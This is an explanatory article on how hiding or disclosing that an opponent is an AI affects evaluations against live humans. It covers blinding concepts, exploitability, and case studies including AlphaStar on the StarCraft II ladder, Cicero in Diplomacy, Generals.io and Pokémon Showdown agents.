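# Blinded and Disclosed AI Identity in Evaluations Against Live Humans

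## What hiding or disclosing an AI opponent changes

Researchers often evaluate AI systems against live people in board games, video games, negotiations or ordinary conversation. In a blinded evaluation, they do not tell participants that their opponent in that encounter is an AI. In a disclosed evaluation, they tell them beforehand. The same system can score differently in the two because people who know they face a machine may try harder, give up sooner, look for its weaknesses, or judge its work by a different standard.

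Blinding comes from medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials, repeats the tradition that Benjamin Franklin was the first to use it. He is said to have shown that mesmerism, an eighteenth-century healing technique, was a sham by blindfolding people so they could not tell when he was applying it. *Expert consensus on clinical trial design guidelines for FLASH radiotherapy* calls a trial single-blind if only the patients don't know whether they got the treatment or a placebo, an inert copy, and double-blind if the people evaluating them don't know either. In practice, researchers use these terms more loosely. A survey of the investigators behind 200 trials described as double-blind found 18 different combinations of people who were actually blinded, and the CONSORT commentary advises authors to state who did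 not know what. The same advice applies to AI tests, where "blind" can describe the opponent, the judge or both.

Blinding guards against two errors, since knowing the treatment can affect both how people behave and how they judge the results. *Planning a clinical research study* distinguishes performance bias, which arises when patients or their carers know the treatment, from detection bias, which arises when the people assessing or analysing the results know it.

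Drug trials use blinding to separate a drug's chemical effect from the effect of patients' expectations. In a match against live opponents, an AI's performance can't be separated from the opponents' behaviour in this way, because its win rate depends partly on how they play. If people change their strategy when they learn they are facing an AI, the disclosed match is still a valid measure of how the AI does against people who know.

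### Five states of knowledge

Testers can tell people a little or a lot about an AI opponent, so "told" and "not told" are too coarse as categories. Most designs leave people in one of five states.

People may not know that an AI is present. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) entered an AI called Cicero in online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances, and told the other players only after the experiments had ended. The website does notify its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes allow AI players, so players had been told that they might meet an AI on the site, but not that one was in their particular game.

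In opt-in blinding, testers instead tell people that some opponents may be AI and get their consent in advance, without revealing which ones. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, players of the video game StarCraft II could click a button for a chance to face AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent, which played anonymously.

In a three-party Turing test, the interrogator knows that exactly one of two partners is an AI and has to work out which. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a recent test in which the interrogator chats with both partners on a split screen for five minutes and then has to pick the human.

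Visitors to Arena, a site that ranks AI models by popular vote, know that they are comparing answers from two AI models but not which ones. The site reveals the models' names after they vote, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Testers disclose the most when they name the AI and let people study its past games. The nearest example is in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, by Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), who built SearchBot to play Diplomacy without conversation. They invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for its weaknesses. Moore and Fried had no past games to study and learned by playing 35 games between them, each against six copies of the bot.

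### Belief, knowledge and the score

A little notation keeps these cases apart. Let *b* be a person's belief that the opponent is an AI, a probability between 0 and 1. Let *k* be what the person knows, or thinks they know, about how that opponent plays. Person *i* chooses a strategy in the light of both, written *s*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *k*ᵢ). If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the average result of agent *a* against strategy *s*, then the agent's score over *n* people is

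$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u\big(a,\; s_i(b_i, k_i)\big).$$

Cicero's opponents presumably assigned a probability near 0 to the possibility that they were playing an AI (*b*). In the three-party Turing test, the interrogator starts with a probability of one half for each partner, and the two must sum to 1. Arena users know they are talking to an AI, but they know little about how that particular AI behaves (*k*). Moore and Fried knew from the start that their opponent was an AI, and they learned more about how it played with every game.

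The two quantities are separate, and *k* can be badly wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player names a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average. The more reasoning a player expects from the others, the lower the sensible guess. The students chose 29 on average against fellow students, and 23 when the experimenters said that the two opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. Students who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well or, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Both models (versions from 2023) had actually chosen 50. This mistake did not hurt the students' chances of winning, since any number below 50 beats two fifties. Practice may explain part of the drop, because every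 student played the human version first.

Announcing an opponent's identity does not by itself set *b*. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran an auction experiment with 1,395 people in which every statement to participants was true. Among participants who had read an unhedged statement that their opponent was human, 61.4% guessed after the last round that it had been an AI. Their beliefs while bidding are unknown, but it would be rash to assume that *b* was 0.

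### The disclosure effect and its three sources

The disclosure effect is the change in an AI's result when testers tell people what it is and change nothing else:

$$D = V_{\text{told}} - V_{\text{not told}}.$$

The agent, the rules and the kind of people have to be the same in the hidden and disclosed conditions. A negative *D* means disclosure lowers the AI's score.

Ferraz and Houf make almost the same distinction, separating an "opponent effect", due to how the system plays, from an "information effect", due to the description alone. Pairs of players bid for a prize of 100 points in an auction where both pay their own bid but only the higher bidder wins, which tempts people to keep raising for too long. Some participants faced another person and others faced one of two AI agents, while the experimenters varied the descriptions separately. With the actual opponent held fixed, learning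 that it was or might be a human raised the median closing price by 6.7% of the prize. Learning that it might be an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered the price by 8.8%, while describing it as just "an AI" had no detectable effect. A given system may therefore have no single disclosure effect, since the wording matters. The experimenters gave each description to a whole session at a time, so other differences between sessions could have affected the results. The results also show only that people's strategies changed; they don't measure *D*, because the closing price is not the AI's score.

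*D* can come from three places, and they call for different remedies.

One is a change in effort or goodwill, which can come from *b* alone, without any knowledge of how the AI plays. In Diplomacy, where a player without allies loses, Brown and colleagues expected people who identified the bot to be biased for or against cooperating with it. In earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had said they tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. Goodwill can also increase. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each side gains by betraying a partner who cooperates), reports that people who could communicate reciprocated with a human partner but cooperated unconditionally with an AI. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the partner's play changed along with its identity, and because fewer than one round in six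 helped distinguish between strategies in the conditions with an AI and communication.

Another source is targeted counter-strategy, in which people use what they know of the AI's habits to beat it. This requires *k*. People can attack a bot just because it is a bot, without any insight into its play, but they need that insight to target a gap it always leaves. In practice, targeted counter-strategy is hard to separate from goodwill, and Ferraz and Houf had the same difficulty. In their exploratory analysis, the "optimal" label made people raise less often when they were already ahead. This might reflect a loss of competitive spirit or a judgement that pushing such a machine is futile, and their data are not enough to tell which.

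The last source is bias in judging. The verdict may shift even when the AI and the person behave exactly as before. Strictly, the formula for *V* then needs an extra term, since the recorded result depends on *b* directly as well as through the strategy. Chess avoids this bias because the rules determine who wins. A vote on which of two answers is better is very open to it, which is why Arena counts only the votes that users cast before they see the names. The CONSORT commentary makes the same distinction for medicine, where blinding the assessor matters a great deal for assessing pain but hardly at all for recording deaths.

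Of the three, biased judging is the easiest to remove. Testers can tell participants whether their opponent is an AI, then give the transcripts to separate judges who haven't been told. Surgeons do something similar when they photograph a lesion before and after treatment and send the pictures to an outside assessor. This fails when the participant is also the judge, as the interrogator is in a Turing test. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guideline on trial protocols, notes the same exception for outcomes such as pain, which patients assess themselves.

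### Average performance and exploitability

Counter-strategy is the source that most affects claims about strength in games. For example, suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors with rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

| Opponent's strategy | Agent's average result per round |
|---|---|
| Random, one third each | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 |
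| Always scissors | +0.25 |
| Always paper | −0.25 |

In the last line, the agent facing paper loses with rock half the time (−0.50), ties with paper, and wins with scissors a quarter of the time (+0.25), for a total of −0.25. Against any mixture of opponents, its average score is how often they play scissors minus how often they play paper, divided by four. The agent would therefore come out ahead against people who play scissors slightly more often than paper.

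Average performance, recorded as *V*, is the agent's mean result against the opponents it meets. Exploitability is how much the agent loses to the strategy that is best against it. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) defines this formally for two-player games as the value of the game, which is the result a perfect player could guarantee, minus the agent's result against a best response. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 and the agent's result against a best response is −0.25, so its exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

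A blinded evaluation against opponents who play at random gives the agent a score of 0, the same as a flawless player would get. Telling those opponents "this is an AI" changes nothing if they keep playing at random. Telling them how often the agent plays each move lowers its score to −0.25 if they all use that information, or to −0.025 if only one in ten does. In this example, disclosure affects the score only through *k*. An opponent could also find the habit unaided, but it takes about 32 rounds for the expected surplus of rock to reach two standard errors above chance. Someone who meets the agent once, under a name they will never see again, has no chance of finding it.

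A good result in a blinded evaluation is weak evidence of how well an AI resists exploitation. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) write that AlphaStar's blind conditions estimated its strength while circumstances stayed roughly constant, but did not directly measure how it would stand up to exploitation under repeated play.

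Exploitability is hard to measure in large games. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts the limit for computing an exact best response at about the size of heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. In larger games, testers have to search for a strong counter-strategy, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability. One way to search is to invite human experts to try to exploit the agent.

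Gray and colleagues tested SearchBot both anonymously and with its identity disclosed. Playing anonymously on a public website, it scored 26.6% over 116 games, where an average player in a seven-player game gets 14.3%. Two experts, Moore and Fried, then played against six copies of it, knowing it was a bot and trying to exploit it, and scored only 5.7%. They had scored 39.1% against an older bot in the same format, so the test could expose a bot's weaknesses. But a program that the researchers trained to exploit an imitation of SearchBot scored at least 42% against the imitation. The imitation is a weaker player than SearchBot, and training against SearchBot itself would have taken too much computation, so how well such a program would do against the original is unknown. Gray and colleagues call the agent "unexploitable by expert humans" in their abstract, but the evidence for this is limited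 to two experts over 35 games.

Low exploitability does not make an agent strong either. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, but it only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes a group of agents that play fixed moves and unite against anyone who deviates. These agents would be hard to exploit but still bad at Diplomacy.

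### Ecological validity

Ecological validity is how closely behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the setting that the test is meant to represent. People sometimes cite it as a reason for blinding, because players who know they are facing a famous bot may try to break it instead of playing normally. It was a reason in AlphaStar's case. Blizzard said AlphaStar played anonymously because DeepMind wanted matches in which players used "their usual mix of strategies".

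The opposite argument comes from medicine. A pragmatic trial tries to stay close to everyday care, and the CONSORT commentary notes that blinding makes it less realistic because real patients know what they are taking. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* similarly defines performance bias as changes in behaviour that result from knowing the treatment and differ from what happens in real-world use. By this definition, a reaction that people will also have in real use is not a bias, and a test that suppresses it is less accurate than one that allows it.

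Whether a test should disclose the AI depends on whether people will know about it when the system is in use. Often they will. Ferraz and Houf note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. For a company that wants to know how its negotiating agent will fare with customers under that rule, a disclosed test is the realistic one, preferably with the wording that customers will read. Targets of fraud, however, get no notice. Ben Bergen, a co-author of the San Diego study, warns of people using bots to talk others out of their social security numbers. To estimate that danger, testers would want participants who suspect nothing. Even the Turing test would understate it, because the interrogators know that a machine is present and their only job is to find it.

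As a system stays in service under one name, its users become familiar with it, and their *k* rises even if nobody planned it. Gray and colleagues measured exploitability because, if a strong bot's style spreads among players, others may learn to beat that style, and a bot that did well at first could end up doing badly. A blinded test of such a system describes its first weeks, but a test against people who have studied its play is a better guide to the following year.

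## Undisclosed AI players on public game ladders

A ladder is a public ranking in which a game server pairs players of similar strength and updates their ratings after each game. Ladders are convenient for blinded evaluations because an AI can join with an ordinary account and face strangers who already play under invented names and have their own ratings to protect. The server also finds the opponents and records the results.

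Most of the ladder games in this section are two-player games with a clear winner, so disclosure can't bias a judge's verdict or, as it could in Cicero's Diplomacy games, lead players to refuse an alliance with the AI. It can still change how hard people try and whether they target the AI's habits.

### AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each plays as Terran, Protoss or Zerg, races that call for different strategies. In July 2019 the game's publisher invited players in Europe to opt in to matches against DeepMind's AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues report that most players opted in, and AlphaStar played only against them.

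Blizzard would not reveal when or how often AlphaStar would be online because it wanted people to use their normal strategies and every game to take place under the same conditions. The usual matchmaking system paired the players, and games against AlphaStar affected a player's rating like any others, so opponents had the normal reason to try. AlphaStar did not learn from these games. David Silver, who co-led the project, describes the question in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* as "how well does this pool of humans perform against us?"

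Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and AlphaStar did not receive their identities either. It played under anonymous account names, which did not identify it as an AI because people on the ladder often use them too.

DeepMind tested three versions, each with all three races:

| Version | Training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games | 30 | Average rating 3,699, above 84% of players |
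| Midpoint | Plus 27 days in a league of AI players | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | Plus 44 days in the league | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835; above 99.8% of players |

AlphaStar played 360 games on a server with about 90,000 ranked players. At most one ranked player in 250 could have met it, so most opponents had good reason to assume they were playing a human. Players near the top were more likely to meet it. Only about 180 ranked above the final version, which often played professionals, and someone in that small pool might well have wondered whether an opponent was an AI. Vinyals and colleagues do not report asking opponents what they believed.

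### How players found the accounts

The blinding failed during the midpoint run. According to Scientific American, players noticed after 50 games that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. They watched replays and saw the account owner doing things hardly any human could do.

DeepMind stopped the run while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, so the midpoint result probably understates that version's strength. Vinyals and colleagues date the loss of anonymity to game 50 but count 60 games per race. Opponents in the last ten games for each race may therefore have been able to look up the accounts, which would make those games unintentionally disclosed. Ten games per race are far too few to show whether this affected the results.

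For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly. This removed the first clue, which came from account records. It did less to hide the second, the agent's style of play, because anyone could still see it in a replay.

Because DeepMind split the games across accounts, it could not use the rating that Blizzard's server builds up from one account's history and had to calculate AlphaStar's rating itself.

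### From wins to a rating

Blizzard supplied the model behind its ratings. The probability that a player with rating *r* beats an opponent with rating *r*ᵢ is

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - r_i}{400\sqrt{2 + u^2 + u_i^2}}\right) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right).$$

Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. *u* and *u*ᵢ are the uncertainties of the two ratings, and setting both to the server's minimum of 0.1 gives the 568. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 568 points ahead wins 84% of the time.

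DeepMind set AlphaStar's rating to the value of *r* that made the agent's wins and losses most likely. As a check, the team applied the same method to the last 200 matches of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player, and got 6,334. The server's own average for him was 6,336.

AlphaStar's final version won 61 of its 90 games (68%), but that percentage means little without the opponents' ratings. Ladders are designed to match players of equal strength, so anyone with a settled rating, even a beginner, wins about half the time. The final version presumably won more because its accounts started with the midpoint version's ratings, which were too low for it.

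Nobody ran a disclosed version of this trial, but the rating formula can convert a hypothetical drop in win rate into rating points. Suppose the same opponents had known they were facing AlphaStar, and its win rate had dropped from 68% to 55%. A 68% win rate corresponds to a lead of 266 points over the opposition, since Φ(266/568) is about 0.68, and a 55% win rate to a lead of 71 points. AlphaStar's rating would have been about 195 points lower. For comparison, its Protoss and Zerg ratings were 440 points apart.

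With 90 disclosed games beside the 90 blinded ones, a test at the usual 5% level would probably miss a true drop of 13 percentage points, which is only 1.8 standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 215 games in each condition.

The calculation also assumes that results are independent and that nothing changes from one game to the next. This is reasonable if opponents meet AlphaStar once without knowing it. If they recognised AlphaStar and got better at beating it, its rating would depend on how long the trial lasted.

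### The announced matches of December 2018

AlphaStar had already played people who knew it was an AI. In December 2018 it played five games each against TLO and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten.

The AI won all ten disclosed games and 61 of 90 blinded games, but these results don't show whether disclosure helped it, because almost everything else changed too. In the ten disclosed games, the 2018 agent could see the map without moving a camera and had looser limits on how fast it could act. It played one race against one race on a single map, and TLO was not playing the race he plays professionally. Critics objected at the time to the agent's superhuman speed and precision. An early version with a camera lost a follow-up game against MaNa.

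DeepMind then tightened the limits in consultation with professional players before the ladder trial. TLO, who advised the team and co-authored its paper, said the restricted agent felt very different from the one in the show match.

In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan recalls that when Blizzard announced the ladder trial, he expected AlphaStar to beat everyone in blind games, even though he knew about the tighter limits. He later called this prediction "rather decidedly wrong". He had reasoned that DeepMind only announces something when it is very confident of the result, but he now suspects that it disclosed this trial partly for legal reasons. If so, the opt-in notice is weak evidence of how well DeepMind expected AlphaStar to do.

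### AlphaGo's anonymous games, and DeepNash

DeepMind had used anonymity before AlphaStar. Around New Year 2017, an account called Master won 60 fast online games of Go without a loss, many against leading professionals, including Ke Jie of China. DeepMind then revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in an announced match.

Comparing the two results reveals little about the effect of disclosure. By the usual 95% standard, 60 wins out of 60 imply a true win rate of at least 95%, while three out of three imply only that it is at least 37%. The records are therefore consistent with either no disclosure effect or a very large one. The conditions also differed, because Ke Jie had far more time to think in the announced match and could study Master's games beforehand. And if a program is strong enough to win every game whether or not people know what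 it is, its win rate can't show whether disclosure changed how they played.

DeepNash, DeepMind's agent for Stratego, is harder to classify. Stratego is a two-player board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces and bluff about it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agent won 84% of its games against expert human players on Gravon, an online games platform, and reached the top three of both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. The games can't be counted as blinded just because they took place online, since neither the win rate nor the rank shows whether opponents knew they were playing an AI.

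Disclosure might also matter less for an agent like DeepNash, which learns to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent cannot exploit an exact equilibrium strategy, even after studying it. DeepNash only approximates one, so it may still have some weaknesses.

### A Hearthstone agent that changed as it climbed

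Ladder tests no longer need a company the size of DeepMind. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes an agent for Hearthstone Battlegrounds that AI research agents built in 20 days. In this game, eight players buy and arrange creatures that fight automatically, until one player is left.

The agent played 392 games on the ordinary ranked ladder, using Ma and Wang's account. It named every action, and a person pressed the corresponding shortcut key without making any decisions. Ma and Wang discuss the ethics of this arrangement but do not mention telling opponents anything. The opponents probably took the agent for a person, since an ordinary account and human keypresses would have given them few clues, but this is an inference.

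The account's rating rose from 6,000 to 14,007 over those games and later reached about 15,000, which put it among the server's top 100. Technical failures, such as the client stopping or leaving a turn unfinished, affected 96 games. Excluding those games, the agent's average placement was 3.22, where 4.5 is average for eight players, and it came first 16.4% of the time.

That average does not describe any single player, because the project produced 23 versions of the agent and tried most of them on the ladder. The research agents also used the live games to find faults in their simulator and to make their training opponents more like the people the agent met. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but the rising rating reflects changes in the agent as well as the strength of any one version. AlphaStar's trial, by contrast, kept testing separate from training.

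The ladder exposed a failure that had not appeared in the simulator. One version finished first in 24.2% of games in the simulated test, compared with 12.8% for its predecessor, but its ladder rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Client failures affected 18 of those games, but Ma and Wang also traced part of the fall to weak play in the early and middle stages of the game.

The claim that the agent rivals the server's best players rests on a small sample. The agent's last 20 entries on a public leaderboard tracker gave an estimated average placement of 1.60, against 2.34 for the ten highest-rated players. Over 46 logged games without failures, its newest versions averaged 2.37. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since the tracker estimates placements from rating changes, but the agent's average was worse over the larger sample.

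### A fixed agent that met the same people repeatedly

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested one fixed version of their agent. Generals.io is a strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, seeing only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the researchers ran the agent on two accounts to collect games twice as fast. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with the trial.

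It is unclear whether this counts as undisclosed play. The agent connected through the site's public interface for bots, but Straka and colleagues do not report what they told other players or whether the site marked the agent's accounts as bots. The accounts were called Average Joe and `L_7d_gae90_30k_ema`, and anyone familiar with machine learning would recognise the second name as the label of a training run. Earlier versions of the agent had used the Average Joe account before the trial began.

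Whatever players knew at the start, some of them had plenty of opportunity to learn what the agent was. Its 1,147 games involved only 173 opposing accounts, and two people played a third of the games. One of them was Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player of all time. Mithraaaa played the agent 256 times, including a few games after the trial ended, and lost 189. Anyone who played an opponent that often very likely formed a view of what it was.

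If opponents learned to counter the agent, this kind of record ought to show it, because the agent could not change in response. Straka and colleagues report no trend over time for any regular opponent. After the two-month window, the agent won five of seven games against Mithraaaa and seven of eight against shimatetsu, who were the two highest-rated humans. These later results show no sign of a trend either, but fifteen games is a small sample.

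The weekly standings suggest the same thing. The agent's lead over the best other player was 2.7 points in the first week and between 16 and 21 in each of the last three. This is weak evidence too, because the site's ratings rise as an account plays more games, and the ladder began a new season in the middle of the trial. The researchers have released the replays, so anyone could put the 256 games in order and check whether Mithraaaa improved.

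### PokaiTrainer with and without disclosure

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a program that plays the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon, in which each player controls two creatures at a time and both players choose their moves simultaneously. The program played on the ladder of Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator, and Yu did not tell its opponents that it was a program.

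Yu later offered the agent as a practice partner, and any user could challenge it by messaging the account. Challengers knew they were facing an AI, and after each game it posted a summary of the strategy it had calculated for itself and the one it had predicted for them.

| | Ladder | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Did opponents know? | Not told | Yes |
| Games won by the agent | 365 of 681 (53.6%) | 98 of 154 (63.6%) |
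| Matches won by the agent | 169 of 292 (57.9%) | 57 of 83 (68.7%) |
| Opponents | Matched by rating | 13 volunteers with unknown ratings |

The agent did ten percentage points better against people who knew it was an AI and could read its reasoning afterwards. If disclosure caused the difference, telling people they were playing an AI helped it.

Self-selection is a more likely explanation. On the ladder, the server chose opponents near the agent's rating, but the challengers chose themselves, and nothing ensured that they were equally good. In 52 of the 83 matches, the agent used a team that the challenger had supplied, so some challengers may have been more interested in seeing how the program handled their team than in winning. The match formats and the agent's computing budget also varied.

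Two enthusiasts played 106 of the 154 games. Against the other challengers, the agent won 28 of 48 games, or 58%. Chance alone could easily explain the difference between that and the 54% on the ladder.

These two opponents also provide a small test of whether people learn to beat the agent. Against the one who played more, the agent won 27 of the first 36 games and 21 of the next 36, as would be expected if that person was learning. Against the other, it won 10 of the first 17 and 12 of the next 17. Yu concludes that the data neither show nor rule out adaptation by a persistent opponent, which seems right, since the drop against the first is only about 1.5 standard errors.

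To isolate the effect of disclosure, Yu would have had to start with people who had all agreed to play the agent, then tell a random half of them which games were against it.

### What a ladder rating measures

A ladder rating is good evidence of how an agent does against people near its own level who are trying to win. When nobody is near that level or above it, the rating can show that the agent is stronger than its opponents, but it is a less precise measure of how much stronger. Straka and colleagues estimate from the Generals.io results that their agent would win half its games against a player rated 132, but the highest-rated human it met had 109. When they use only games against players rated 90 or more, the estimate is 123, with a range from 108 to 217.

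Ratings are also noisy. PokaiTrainer's first account reached the top 500 with a peak of 1,492, but dropped out within ten matches. Yu therefore reports a range of 1,350 to 1,400, to which the first two accounts kept returning. The second account used a slower setting that had won 59.6% of direct games against the first account's setting. After 75 matches each, their ladder results did not clearly differ, so a disclosure effect of similar size could easily have gone unnoticed too.

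Ma and Wang point out that a Battlegrounds rating reflects accumulated wins as much as strength, because it can rise only as fast as someone plays. A strong newcomer may therefore have the same rating as a weaker regular.

Letting players opt in can change which opponents a rating is based on. AlphaStar's ratings came from games against people who had agreed to face it. Most players agreed, so including the rest probably would not have changed the overall results much, but Vinyals and colleagues do not separately report how many of the strongest few hundred agreed, and a rating at that level depends on them. If the best players were especially likely to refuse, AlphaStar's rank would overstate its strength. Playing people without asking them avoids this selection but raises an ethical problem. Opponents can also still leave once a game has begun, as they did during the first game in 13 of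 PokaiTrainer's 292 ladder matches.

How often people play the agent matters most for claims about exploitability. PokaiTrainer's ladder matches were best of three, so an opponent had at most two games to learn from before the last one. The agent won 53% of first games, 51% of second games and 62% of third games, which gives no sign that people were finding its weaknesses. However, two games give opponents little time to find them, and third games were played only when the first two were split.

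A further experiment by Yu shows that two agents can have equal average results even when one is much easier to exploit. He swapped in a different search method for the part of his agent that approximates an equilibrium, and the new version and the original were almost exactly equal in 2,048 games against each other. He then tested each version against an opponent that could see its move probabilities and picked the best reply. This opponent won 49.6% of games against the original and 83.6% against the new version. The two versions might well have earned the same rating on a ladder of strangers who each play a few games and move on.

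## Undisclosed play where the AI needs allies: Cicero in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a harder case than a two-player ladder game because nobody does well alone. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who takes 18 wins outright. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once, and their promises aren't binding. When two equally supported units try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so progress tends to depend on support from another player's units. The equilibrium strategies that protect a player in a two-player game like Stratego don't guarantee safety in Diplomacy, because the other six players can agree to attack. A player nobody will work with can't expect to win, so telling people which player is the AI could decide its result before the game starts.

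### The 2022 league

Meta's Cicero combines a language model, which writes the messages, with a planning program that predicts the other players' moves and chooses Cicero's. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, it played 40 games against 82 people in a league on the website webDiplomacy.net. Players could not see each other's usernames during a game, and they had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero sent an average of 130 messages per game, according to Meta AI.

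If nobody had won by the end of the game year 1908, the league divided the points in proportion to the square of each player's supply centres, *C*:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

For example, if five survivors hold 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres, the leader has 35% of the centres but gets 52% of the points.

Brown and colleagues report that Cicero averaged 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. That ratio slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and every point Cicero gains comes from the people it is compared with. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

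Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Nine people had higher averages, but six of them had played only once. Among the 18 people who played at least five games, one did better than Cicero, averaging 35% over 11 games.

No in-game message suggested that a player thought they were talking to an AI. After one game, a player said in chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. Brown and colleagues think the short turns helped Cicero avoid detection, because people in a hurry make similar mistakes. The lack of voiced suspicion is weak evidence of what players believed, especially since Diplomacy rewards them for keeping suspicions to themselves.

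Cicero found allies, but it coordinated with people less than they did with each other, even when they presumably took it for human. It took part in an average of 2.6 moves per game that one player made with another's support, compared with 3.5 for human players. An earlier Meta agent that ignores conversation would have averaged 1.6 in the same games.

### Why Meta did not tell the players

Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players that they were facing an AI. They wanted to see how well Cicero could pass as human, which required that players not be warned. They also thought that disclosure would make the evaluation unfair, because players would favour or avoid the agent for being an AI. Their evidence was comments from players who had tried to identify the agent in earlier games without dialogue. Those players often failed because moves alone were not enough to identify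 it.

When the researchers told participants about Cicero, they also asked for consent to publish their conversations and gave them ways to get in touch. Debriefing is a common remedy when researchers withhold information, but here it came after anyone who would have refused to play had already played.

### The earlier games without conversation

Brown and colleagues cite *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) for the comments about hunting for the agent. But the games against people in that paper had only two players, so nobody had to pick the agent out from several opponents. The comments better fit a tournament in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

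In that tournament, 62 people played 200 games of "no-press" Diplomacy, the version without conversation. Each game had six people and one of four AI agents. Players knew that every game included an AI but not which player it was, so at the start each person could assume a one-in-six chance that any given opponent was the AI. The organisers paid players by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion.

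The agent Diplodocus-High averaged a score of 27% and came first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Another version, Diplodocus-Low, averaged 26% and came third. The margins of error are too large to show that either was better than the best people. But the result shows that an AI can do well among people who know it is there but can't tell which player it is.

It is unclear whether the hunting lowered Diplodocus's score. SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues entered anonymously on a public website, scored 30.9% when they recalculated its results with the scoring formula above. Diplodocus-High scored lower against people who had been told that an AI was playing, even though it was much stronger in games among AI agents, where it averaged 28% to SearchBot's 7%. This is what one would expect if warned players had attacked the AI, but the four-point difference is smaller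 than its standard error of about five points, so it could easily be due to chance. The games also differed in opponents, pace and length, and SearchBot's developers kept updating it during the trial.

Another entrant, DORA, shows that success in a two-player game can reveal little about how an AI will do in a game that needs allies. DORA learned entirely by playing against itself. Its developers invited top players to face it in a two-player version of Diplomacy and let them practise against it as much as they liked, but it still took 87% of the points over 26 games. In the seven-player tournament, it averaged 13%, slightly less than an equal share, and finished 32nd. Experts who reviewed its games criticised it for picking unnecessary fights and cooperating badly.

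### Is shunning a bias or part of the task?

The argument for hiding the AI is that players may shun it for reasons unrelated to how well it plays. At the start of a game, the seven players are in roughly similar positions, and those who want to form an alliance need to agree on a victim. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that choosing the AI is a simple way to break the symmetry. Players might also target a person with a conspicuous label. A score from a game played this way would largely measure the effect of the label.

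The argument against undisclosed play is that Diplomacy is about winning over people who have good reasons not to trust you. Human players with a reputation for betrayal have to do this too. Bakhtin and colleagues say that knowing other players' styles and choosing allies accordingly is a significant part of the game. By this standard, an agent that can persuade a suspicious neighbour to ally with it is a better diplomat than one that succeeds only when nobody knows it is an AI.

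Both arguments are partly right because people can avoid an AI for two different reasons. Some might avoid it only because they believe it is an AI (*b*), which biases a test of playing skill. Others might avoid it because of what they know about its play (*k*), and doing so is part of playing Diplomacy well. One expert who reviewed anonymised games thought Diplodocus-High would be unpleasant to play against and hard to work with. Anyone who refused to ally with it for that reason would be judging it as they would judge a person.

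The Cicero league removed both kinds of shunning. Usernames were hidden, so players could not tell how an opponent, human or AI, had treated them in earlier games. Giving everyone a permanent pseudonym would have let reputations form without revealing who was an AI, but players might have worked out which account was the bot, as they did with AlphaStar.

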